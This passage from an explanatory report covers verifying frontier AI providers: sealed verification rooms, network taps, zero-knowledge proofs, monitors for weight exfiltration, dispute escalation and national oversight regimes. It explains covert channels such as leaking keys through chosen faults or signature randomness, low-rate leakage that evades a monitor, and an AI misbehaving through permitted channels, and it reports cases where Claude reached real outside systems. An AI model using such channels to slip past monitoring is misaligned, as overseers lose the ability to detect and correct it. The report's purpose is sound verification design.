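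Comparing clusters is useful only if they don't share a weakness, so Cankaya wants them to have independent suppliers and little code in common. For now, this conflicts with exact replay, which for most frontier models requires the provider's type of chip. All three executors would have to use that chip, and only the instructors could differ. A flaw in the chip might then produce the same wrong result three times, although the hidden answer makes it hard to produce a wrong result that helps anyone.

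The evaluation environment is still only a design, but engineers have built systems that work on similar principles. Aircraft and spacecraft carry redundant computers that compare their outputs, mainly to catch faults rather than attacks. Cankaya considers the closest precedent to be TrustGuard, a research system in which a small trusted "sentry" repeats the arithmetic of an untrusted processor before it lets any output leave. The prototype sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that a formal proof of correctness is realistic. Another project, SAFER PATH, put a small trusted controller in charge of many untrusted processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip instead of hardware from different suppliers.

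### Problems inside the room

The third cluster needs much less trust than a neutral operator would, although it appears to bring back the third party that the design was supposed to make unnecessary. It cannot send anything out unless the provider's machine agrees, so the provider does not depend on the third party's discretion. It is mainly useful when the provider's and verifier's machines disagree, because its result suggests which one is wrong. This use still requires each side to believe that the other has not bribed or pressured the third party. By Cankaya's standard, the third party would also have to make its own trusted chips, which few countries can do.

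#### Leaks through faults

The agreed limit on deliberate faults matters because the verifier's machine handles the weights and customers' messages, and could leak information through those faults. Cankaya counts one leaked bit per fault, but a rare fault can reveal more because its position among the checks also carries information. Suppose the environment runs 3,000 checks a day and the agreement tolerates one fault a day. The machine can send one of 3,000 different signals, or almost 12 bits, by choosing which check to spoil. That rate is too slow to steal a model, but it would leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over three weeks. If the environment released only one combined verdict per day, the machine could leak only one bit a day, and leaking the key would take more than eight months.

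Radio waves and power lines can carry far more. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold such signals below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That limit may be enough around the provider's ordinary servers, because a provider would need more bandwidth to make much use of secret work. But it is too loose around a machine that belongs to the verifier and holds the provider's weights, since a thousand bits per second adds up to about 11 megabytes a day, and Cankaya acknowledges that even a few leaked bits could matter. The reply is that the verifier's machines would fill only a few racks, which can be guarded with a degree of caution that would be impractical for a whole data centre.

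#### Power, installation and repair

The draft leaves open how to supply the room with electricity without creating a path for signals, what device will produce the light that carries the data to the splitters for copying, and how to safely install machines that at least one party distrusts.

Repairs would need strict rules as well. A broken machine from the verifier's cluster may still contain weights, so its owner could not simply take it back for diagnosis. The two sides might have to destroy it on site, and each replacement would be another chance to bring in rigged parts.

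Putting a room in every data centre keeps confidential data on site, but each additional room is another place that can leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the provider would have to send its data to them.

Cankaya also leaves open where the verifier's end of the communication link should be. A provider that controls equipment along the link could drop messages before they arrive. One suggestion is to place a device that represents the verifier in or near the data centre. The network taps could also sign a running summary of all their hashes, so that the verifier could detect a missing message.

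#### Objections from readers

One online commenter disputed the claim in Cankaya's draft that the two sides need no mutually trusted chips. The commenter argued that they at least need a way of tracking chips that both trust, because a government that can build a secret data centre has no reason to cheat in a monitored one. Cankaya agreed, but treats the problem as outside the draft's scope and expects the solution to be more political than technical.

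The reader who warned that burdensome monitoring would drive work to other hardware was thinking of exact replay, which would force providers to freeze all their software or retest it constantly. Cankaya pointed out that common inference software gives repeatable results. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that exact repeatability slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. But in another common set-up, which splits each layer of the model across several chips, existing settings for repeatability reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%. The paper proposes custom software to avoid that loss.

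A third objection is that the draft considers only two groups of people who may cheat each other, not an AI system that misbehaves on its own. Such a system could do harm through permitted channels. Its traffic would match every hash and every rerun would reproduce its answers, so only screening the content could detect it. Fear of getting caught might not deter it either.

### The Glass Perimeter

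*If you can't trust then verify* presents a simplified version of the same design, called "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides' electronics is made of glass. In this version, the verifier's device at the edge of the data centre may send out only a counter, a hash and a digital signature. The signature proves which device produced the hash, so neither side can later forge a record or disown one.

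The provider can recompute the hash but not the signature, because only the verifier's device holds the secret signing key. Many signature methods include a random number, and a rigged device could hide data in that number. To prevent this, the parties would need a method that allows exactly one valid signature for each message.

The Glass Perimeter normally uses two machines for the recomputation, one for each side. A neutral third party's computer is used only after an apparent violation, and the treaty could provide for a team of human inspectors instead. This is sensible because each side's basic protection comes from its own machine. The third party would also see far less data. However, the two sides would have to agree on the third party and install its machine in advance, since they are unlikely to agree on one during a dispute.

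The proposal also reduces the sampling formula to a rule of thumb that after *n* random checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95% sure that less than 3/*n* of the traffic breaks the rules. Ten thousand clean checks therefore still allow violations in up to 0.03% of traffic, or 300,000 out of a billion requests, although the post concludes that this many clean checks a day make cheating almost impossible to hide.

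The post's idea for checking training is more speculative. Some new methods let groups of machines train separately and exchange results only occasionally. A verifier could then check what one group did between exchanges without using the whole data centre, if training can be made exactly repeatable.

### Settling a disagreement with a small referee

When two machines disagree, the third party may not need a machine that can run the whole model. Refereed delegation finds the correct result when two computers make conflicting claims, as long as at least one is honest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* adapts it to neural networks.

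Both computers first commit to a list of every intermediate value in the computation, in a fixed order. Each entry includes a hash of all the values before it, so if two entries match, the lists agree up to that point. The referee asks both computers for the middle entry. If their entries differ, the first disagreement is in the first half of the list. Otherwise, it is in the second half. The referee then does the same with that half.

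With a billion values, about 30 questions are enough to find the first value on which the computers disagree. The computers then reveal the weights and earlier values that produce it, and the referee does that one small calculation. As long as one computer is honest, the referee always accepts the correct claim.

This suits rival states well, because their opposed interests make it unlikely that both machines will report the same false result. The final calculation is mostly multiplying and adding a short list of numbers, so the referee could be a slow, old chip that both sides can inspect. It would receive only a tiny part of the model in each dispute.

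The method requires two honest machines to agree exactly, since the referee would otherwise have to resolve harmless rounding differences. It can settle only what a program computed. If the dispute is about whether an answer helped someone build a weapon, the referee can establish what the screening software reported, but not whether the software was right.

### Proofs that keep the data with the provider

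Cankaya's second plan would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the provider convince the verifier that a computation is correct without revealing the secret data used in it. The provider does all the work on its own machines, so none of the verifier's equipment has access to the weights.

In mathematical terms, the provider proves that it knows a secret *w* for which

C(x, w) = y

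Here *C* is a public computation, *x* is its public input and *y* its public output. For a language model, *w* includes the weights. The provider commits to them in advance, so the proof ties the answer to a particular model. According to *NanoZK* (2026), such proofs protect customers from a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model or invents an answer without running the advertised one.

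#### How a proof works

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses a method that checks such a multiplication without repeating it. The verifier picks random numbers, and the provider must show that the sum of all the entries in the result, weighted using those numbers, is correct. If even one entry is wrong, the sum will almost certainly be wrong, because the random numbers come from a range of about 2²⁵⁴ values. The provider commits to its tables before it sees the random numbers, so it cannot adapt the tables to them.

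For steps that do not consist of addition and multiplication, such as exponentials, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. A complete table for the exponentials in a language model would be far too long, so Sun and colleagues split each number into five parts and use a table of 65,536 entries for each part. Multiplying the results gives the exponential of the original number, because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b.

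#### What a proof costs

One A100 chip took 803 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights. The experiments used sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the 803 seconds cover one pass over all 2,048, or about 0.4 seconds per token. The proof was 188 kilobytes long, and the verifier checked it in about four seconds.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the computation the proof covers. Sun and colleagues describe it as a proof of the entire inference process, but Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepProve* that zkLLM handles only particular components. The reported speeds give the objection some support. The zkLLM figure works out at about 153 tokens per minute for a 13-billion-weight model. Gailly and colleagues prove 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a far smaller model, yet report that this is 20 to 60 times faster than the state of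 the art. The two figures are unlikely to describe the same task, although different hardware may explain part of the gap.

Other published figures are also hard to compare. *zkGPT* (2025) reports a proof for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, and Gailly and colleagues say this proof covers a single token. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, noze's summary of results up to August 2026, cites a preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core.

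| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 803 seconds | One pass over 2,048 tokens |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds | One token, according to Gailly and colleagues |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | All generated tokens |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | All generated tokens |
| DeepProve, on several machines | Not specified in the summary of results | Up to 1,855 tokens per minute | All generated tokens |

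Proofs at these speeds are too slow to produce for every answer, but a verifier that samples needs only a few thousand. Cankaya imagines a company that sets aside 100 of its 200,000 chips, or 0.05%, to produce proofs at zkLLM's speed. Those chips would complete about 10,800 proofs a day. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% sure that less than 0.028% of the requests were false.

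Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large, so the same assurance would require 1,000 chips. zkLLM's tests showed about the same ratio. But Sun and colleagues attribute that trend partly to larger models making better use of the chip, and this gain must stop once the chip is fully used. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the company would need 10,000 chips, or 5% of its total. The calculation also allows for only one 2,048-token proof per request, while the average request and answer on OpenRouter total about 6,000 tokens.

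*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. The provider commits to the intermediate values of a computation, and the verifier follows a few random paths from the output back to the input, recomputing each value along the way. The check is good at detecting a substantially different model, but it is not zero-knowledge. It reveals some weights and intermediate values, so rival states would have to run it inside the sealed room.

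#### The rounding problem

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, for which the order of addition never matters, but AI chips use floating-point numbers, which they round after each step. Sun and colleagues therefore multiply the model's numbers by 65,536 and round them to whole numbers before proving anything. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises only from 6.520 to 6.528.

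The proof then describes a slightly different computation from the one that served the customer, so an honest answer can fail the check when tokens are nearly tied. Accepting near matches would allow hidden messages, as it does in the statistical tests.

The provider could also use whole-number arithmetic when serving its customers. The company Attestable announced practical proofs for language models in August 2026. According to noze, its system uses whole numbers for matrix multiplication and handles up to 16,000 tokens, and its early results come from a single H100 chip. Alternatively, the proof could reproduce the chip's rounding. Cankaya considers this possible in principle, but nobody knows how much computation it would add.

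Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to solve the rounding problem for training. Their proof software would have built-in instructions for the floating-point formats that AI chips use. When the verifier challenges a training step, the provider reruns that step on its own chips and feeds the intermediate values into the proof software. The software confirms that these values match earlier commitments and checks a random selection of the calculations, without repeating the training itself.

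The team estimates that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a usable prototype would take about 36 months. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate of roughly 500,000 times the cost of training. The 2% to 10% figure covers only the provider's extra work during training, not the cost of producing the proofs. The complete system does not exist yet, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models or training spread over several data centres.

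#### What proofs cannot replace

Proofs could replace the sealed room but not the network recorder, because a provider can produce a valid proof of a computation that never served a customer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep an independent recorder on the network because a provider could otherwise make up a consistent set of commitments for a training run that never took place.

Zero-knowledge proofs also work poorly for secret tests, because the provider runs the computation and so normally has to know the test. In a sealed room, the verifier can run a test that the provider never sees. A check for dangerous biological knowledge might therefore still need the room, even if proofs become efficient enough for everything else.

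The two plans can be combined. If the parties keep the hashes and the data behind them, a verifier can later demand a proof for a record that has already passed the check in the sealed room. Cankaya points out that a provider who takes over the verifier's machine today would therefore have to forge results that future proofs would not contradict.

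## Deciding what a failed check means

A failed check means that a record and a computation do not match. The provider may have cheated, but a chip may have malfunctioned or an engineer may have recorded the wrong software version. Cankaya's draft distinguishes three kinds of failure and leaves open how to investigate them, because that is partly a political question.

### Three kinds of failure

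| Failure | Innocent explanations | Guilty explanations | Evidence to look for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider cannot produce data that match the hash | A disk failed, or the manifest points to the wrong stretch of traffic | The provider deleted or altered the data | Backup copies and neighbouring records |
| Recomputation gives a different output | The provider recorded the wrong settings, or a chip made an error | A different model ran, or the provider hid extra work in the batch | Reruns with similar settings and on the original chip |
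| The checking machines disagree | One machine has a bug or a memory error | One side is blocking a verdict, or leaking secrets through deliberate faults | Repeated runs, and the first step at which the results differ |

Missing data are the easiest case to settle. The provider checks every hash when the tap sends it, so if it raised no objection then, it can hardly blame the tap later. It can still claim to have lost the data, but an agreement could require several copies in separate places. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, independently of the others. With two copies, a verifier that makes 3,000 checks a day would find both lost about once a year. With three copies, it would find all three lost about once in a thousand years, and the agreement could reasonably treat such a loss as a breach, whatever the motive.

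A recomputation that gives a different output is harder to interpret. If the provider recorded the wrong settings, the right ones should reproduce the output exactly, so investigators can try the likely candidates. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* suggests starting with the number format, which had the largest effect on the results, followed by the code for the attention layers and the type of chip. Batch size mattered less. The effect of software updates varied. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 of Nvidia's CUDA software gave identical results on the A100, but the model's intermediate values differed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1.

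If correcting the reported software version makes the recomputation match every digit, the failed check was probably caused by a clerical error. A corrected batch size is more suspicious, because a provider that hid a request in the batch would also have reported the wrong size.

If the checking machines disagree, investigators can use the search procedure from refereed delegation to find the first value on which they differ. A machine that gives the same wrong value every time probably has a bug or a defect. An error that disappears on the second run could be deliberate or the result of a passing memory fault, and investigators can tell these apart only by how often they occur.

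### Chips that fail without warning

Chips sometimes compute a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caused 1.4% of the unexpected chip interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, and that Google encountered it every week or two while training Gemini. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from the Llama 3 data that a data centre with 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If 1.4% of these are silent errors, the data centre has one or two a day, plus any that nobody notices.

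Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in an Nvidia data-centre chip and collected about 25,000 cases of silent corruption. About 51% of the wrong values were zeros and 48% were ordinary-looking numbers. Only 1% were infinities or invalid values, which software checks often look for. The errors tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8 or 16 positions.

An investigator with access to the intermediate values could look for these patterns. However, the team did not test whether doing so would distinguish faults from tampering, and a provider that knew the patterns could imitate them.

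Rerunning the work on the original chip is a better test, because a permanent defect should produce the same error again. The provider should therefore have to set the suspect machine aside as soon as a check fails. If the error does not recur, that does not prove cheating, because *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that hardware faults can be intermittent.

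An alarm in the provider's fault log would also support its explanation, if the provider committed to the log before it learned of the challenge. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that caught 63% of the faults its developers injected while training one small model and 71% while training another, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. Because the detector missed about a third of the faults, the absence of an alarm would be only weak evidence against the provider's explanation.

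### The attribution problem

Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling a malfunction from a deliberate violation the attribution problem. If a provider can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction, it has little to fear from detection. In Gan's illustrative model, if investigators wrongly accept this excuse half the time, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating doubles from 32% to 64%. But if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

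Nuclear inspectors faced an ambiguous result of this kind in Iran. Samples from the Fordow plant contained uranium particles of up to 83.7% purity, although Iran was enriching only to 60% there. Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations" during a change of equipment. Daily Maverick (2023) reported that the spike could have been accidental but was relatively large, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already criticised Iran for changing the equipment without telling the agency. According to BreakingNews.ie, the agency decided to inspect the plant more often and more intensively while it discussed the matter with Iran. This allowed it to gather more evidence before accepting the explanation or accusing Iran of lying.

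### How much one alarm proves

Baker and colleagues rate verification methods by their false alarms and their chance of detecting a violation. How much an alarm proves depends on both figures and on the share of providers that cheat.

Suppose that 2% of 1,000 monitored sites are cheating. The check detects 95% of cheats and raises a false alarm at 1% of honest sites. It then catches 19 of the 20 cheating sites and wrongly flags about 9.8 of the 980 honest ones. The probability that a flagged site is cheating is

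19 ÷ (19 + 9.8) ≈ 66%

About one accusation in three would be false. If only two of the 1,000 sites were cheating, the probability that an accusation was correct would fall to 16%. With 20 cheating sites and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would rise to 95%.

Failing a second, equally good check would raise the 66% to more than 99% if the two checks' errors were independent, but they often are not. For example, if the provider recorded the wrong software version, an honest site will fail every time the verifier repeats the check with that version. The second check should therefore change whatever could have caused a false alarm in the first.

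### Accumulating evidence over many answers

Some cheating shows up only as a slight excess of mismatches across many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a monitor for this case. Like Rinberg and colleagues' check, it is meant to detect an intruder who smuggles data out in a model's answers.

A trusted machine replays each response with the original random seed and records every token that differs. As in the Token-DiFR score, a mismatch counts for more if the leading token was well ahead of the next. The monitor applies seven yes-or-no tests to each response. The first is whether the response contains any mismatch, and the others are whether it contains one where the lead was larger than a given threshold. The monitor uses honest responses collected beforehand to make a cautious upper estimate, *q*, of how often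 an honest response gets a yes on each test.

The evidence for each question starts at 1. After each response, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here *A* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The monitor sets λ, the weight of the new response, using only earlier responses. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5, a yes multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a no halves it. An honest server gives a yes at most one time in ten, so the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, and the evidence does not tend to grow. If yes answers become more frequent, the evidence can grow very quickly. The monitor averages the evidence across the seven questions and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

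A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not tend to grow has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching 200. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5% for the risk that they underestimated one of the honest rates, for a total of 1%.

This guarantee holds only if the mix of prompts, the model, the hardware and the software stay the same as during calibration, and if the server was honest at that time. A rival state would have to supervise the calibration to be sure the server was honest. A software update may require a new calibration with its own 1% risk, so monthly updates could bring the total to 12% a year.

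#### What the monitor caught and missed

The team tested four open models. For each, it used 250 honest responses for calibration and drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 responses from a separate test set, with repeats allowed. The attacker knew the random seed only in the harder of the two settings, which the team tested at three leakage rates.

| Model | Honest responses with at least one mismatch | Easier setting: median number of responses before an alarm | Harder setting: sequences caught at low, medium and high leakage |
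|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor caught every attack in the easier setting and never raised a false alarm. These results are less general than they look, because each set of 1,000 sequences reuses the same 250 responses.

In the harder setting, the monitor missed nearly all attacks on the two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Honest runs of these models already produce many mismatches, so an attack adds little evidence. The missed attacks leaked at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think rates this low could slow the theft of a whole model but would not protect small secrets.

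The team also tried raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' check labels dangerous. This rule flagged at least 98% of the honest sequences and caught none of the attacks in the easier setting. Rinberg and colleagues did not propose this rule, since they left open how to turn labels for single tokens into an alarm.

#### One per cent across 1,000 sites

If 1,000 honest sites each use a monitor with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, then on average no more than ten will raise one. If the chance were exactly 1% at each site and independent across sites, at least one false alarm would be almost certain.

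To keep the risk at 1% for the whole network, each site's limit would have to fall to 0.001%, which raises the alarm threshold from 200 to 200,000. Because the evidence grows by multiplication, reaching it takes only about 2.3 times as many responses. At the same growth rate, the medians of 6 to 14 responses in the easier setting would become roughly 14 to 32. Calibration would also need many more honest responses.

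### An escalation ladder

Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps that gradually reveal more and end in a finding of either error or malice. The series could look like this:

| Step | Who decides | What it can settle | What the provider reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the check | Nobody, because it is automatic | Passing errors in the checking machines | Nothing new |
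| 2. Test on other hardware and on the original machine | A joint technical team | Defects in a particular chip | Which machine did the work |
| 3. Widen the sample | The verifier, within a quota | Whether the failure is isolated | More customer records, but only inside the sealed room |
| 4. Disclose more | The joint team, with a right for the provider to propose alternatives | Wrong settings and lost data | Software details, fault logs and repair records |
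| 5. Inspect on site | The verifier's government, within a yearly quota | Hidden cables and altered equipment | The layout of the site and some of its equipment |
| 6. Refer to a political body | Either government | Whether there was a breach, and what follows | A summary of the evidence |

The wider sample should concentrate on the machine and period where the check failed. If false records cluster there, a fairly small number of checks should find another. Missing data would go directly to step 4, since there is nothing to recompute.

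Each step also needs a deadline. If the provider misses it, the case should move up a step, because otherwise the provider could avoid a finding by stalling.

#### A limit on unexplained faults

Some mismatches will remain unexplained even at honest sites, so the agreement needs a limit on how many to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the recorded traffic for suspicious failure rates, and trial runs would have to show what rate is normal.

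Suppose an honest site undergoes 3,000 checks a day and averages one unexplained mismatch every ten days. If the agreement allows one mismatch a day, the site has a 13% chance of exceeding the limit at least once in 30 days. A provider that also falsifies 0.01% of its records has an 85% chance. If the agreement instead allows eight mismatches in 30 days, the chance falls to 0.4% for the honest site but only to 84% for the falsifying provider. Counting over a longer period therefore reduces false alarms with little loss of detection, although the verifier may have to wait longer for an answer.

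Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about four of 1,000 honest sites would exceed the limit in any 30-day period. Exceeding it should therefore trigger the next step of the investigation, not a finding of guilt. Disagreements inside the sealed room need a separate, stricter limit, because the verifier's machine could leak secrets through them.

### Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets out a similar series of escalating steps. A state that doubts another's compliance can request an explanation, which is due within 10 days. If the answer is inadequate, the convention's Executive Council can have experts write a factual report. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state can request a special session of all members.

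Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory without first going through these steps. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, by a three-quarter majority of its members. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

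The inspected state may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied. The inspectors report what they found and how well the state cooperated. The Council also considers whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection, and may decide that the accuser should pay part of the cost.

Establishing facts and assigning blame can be separate jobs. The International Peace Institute (2017) explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention's fact-finding mission in Syria had no mandate to say who was responsible for the alleged chemical attacks there. A technical team for AI could also report only that no declared settings reproduce an answer, and leave guilt to a political body. This would shield the experts from some pressure, but the political body might never reach a verdict.

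*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adapts these procedures for AI in a draft treaty. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. Both sides must approve the inspectors, who get access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Each state accepts at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

Unlike the chemical weapons model, the draft would let either the United States or China veto an inspection of itself, because the two countries initially make up its Executive Council, which must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The draft also allows a state with credible evidence of a dangerous violation to take "protective actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes. These are meant as a last resort, normally after measures such as sanctions. But if the accused state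 vetoes an inspection that could have cleared up a misunderstanding, the other may have to choose between ignoring its suspicion and acting on weak evidence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote, would not work in a council of two because nobody would be left to vote. Each state could instead have an automatic right to a fixed number of inspections, such as the draft's limit of 20 a year. A quota would also discourage unfounded requests, since a state that used up its inspections on weak suspicions would have none left for a serious one.

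## Who checks providers under national rules

The two-member council in that draft treaty does not exist yet. For now, the outsiders who check frontier providers are domestic regulators and evaluators that the companies invite. The European Union, the United States and China differ on who should check providers, who pays and what happens after a failure. None of them requires an independent record of traffic or recomputation of recorded answers.

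### Brussels, Washington and Beijing

The European Commission has the strongest legal right to examine a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Its AI Office can demand documents from a provider. If these do not settle whether the provider complies, or if a powerful model may endanger the public across the EU, Article 92 of the Act allows the Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint experts independent of AI providers. Both the Office's staff and the experts work for the Commission and are paid with public money. The Commission can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including source code.

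If a provider fails, the Commission can order it to fix the problem or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine.

Article 92 may be broad enough for the Commission to demand a rerun of recorded answers. But the Act does not require anyone outside the company to record the traffic, so the Commission could rerun only what the provider had chosen to keep.

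The United States relies on a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. Each company promises to control how its models behave, to have an internal team test those controls, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to put a committee of its board in charge of the process. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the clause on auditors, who are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Auditors would therefore judge a company's controls against its own intentions, so weak controls that work as designed would pass.

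Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. The clause does not list what the auditor may see. The auditor reports to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems, but there is no penalty if it doesn't. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of several other technology companies, including Microsoft, attended the meeting without signing. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

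In China the state checks AI providers, and its rules are firmer for public services than for laboratories. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, described the rules in an interview with The Indian Express. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to file the service with regulators and complete a security assessment before launch. Under the binding Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, officials can also inspect the training data and algorithms. If a company breaks the rules, officials can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

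These duties apply to services offered to the public, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. It may also be unclear whether publicly releasing a model's weights counts as a service. Inspectors who examine an algorithm may learn how a company built a model but not which model answered past requests.

China's Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is closer to the concerns of American laboratories. It covers models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, and it recommends that developers validate safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and Zhao notes that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access.

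### What METR could establish at Anthropic

The fullest published example of outside checking comes from METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, argues, among other things, that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Its reasons are that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the potential harm. The report also contains a review of this argument by Claude, the company's own model.

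*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section's argument on behalf of METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

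Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

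Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's own account, so they could not test whether the monitoring worked as described or whether the account was complete. Their reassurance also rests on what the models could not yet do, so it will lose its value as models improve.

METR had much deeper access for its next review, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

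This time Anthropic used its right to redact. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, who wrote "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's acknowledgement that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, so readers had to take more on trust even though METR had learned more from its deeper access.

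#### The missing transcripts

METR's work also helped expose a gap in Anthropic's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests that found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

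The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

The company decided where to look each time and discovered the gap more or less by accident. A network tap on the tests would have recorded the outgoing connections whether or not anyone remembered the transcripts. Random sampling would have helped little. If each of the four incidents occupied one transcript, a verifier who read 3,000 of the 481 million transcripts at random would have had about a 0.0025% chance of finding even one incident.

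### Evaluators inside laboratories

METR's access has since become closer to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier company admit a permanent team of outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, immediately committed the company to the plan. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent.

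The terms followed in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

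Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. It therefore cannot do two of the checks described in earlier sections. Without the architecture, it cannot independently rerun a recorded answer, and without customer data, it cannot tell whether customers are using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Its access is better suited to checking whether the company's safety practices match its promises.

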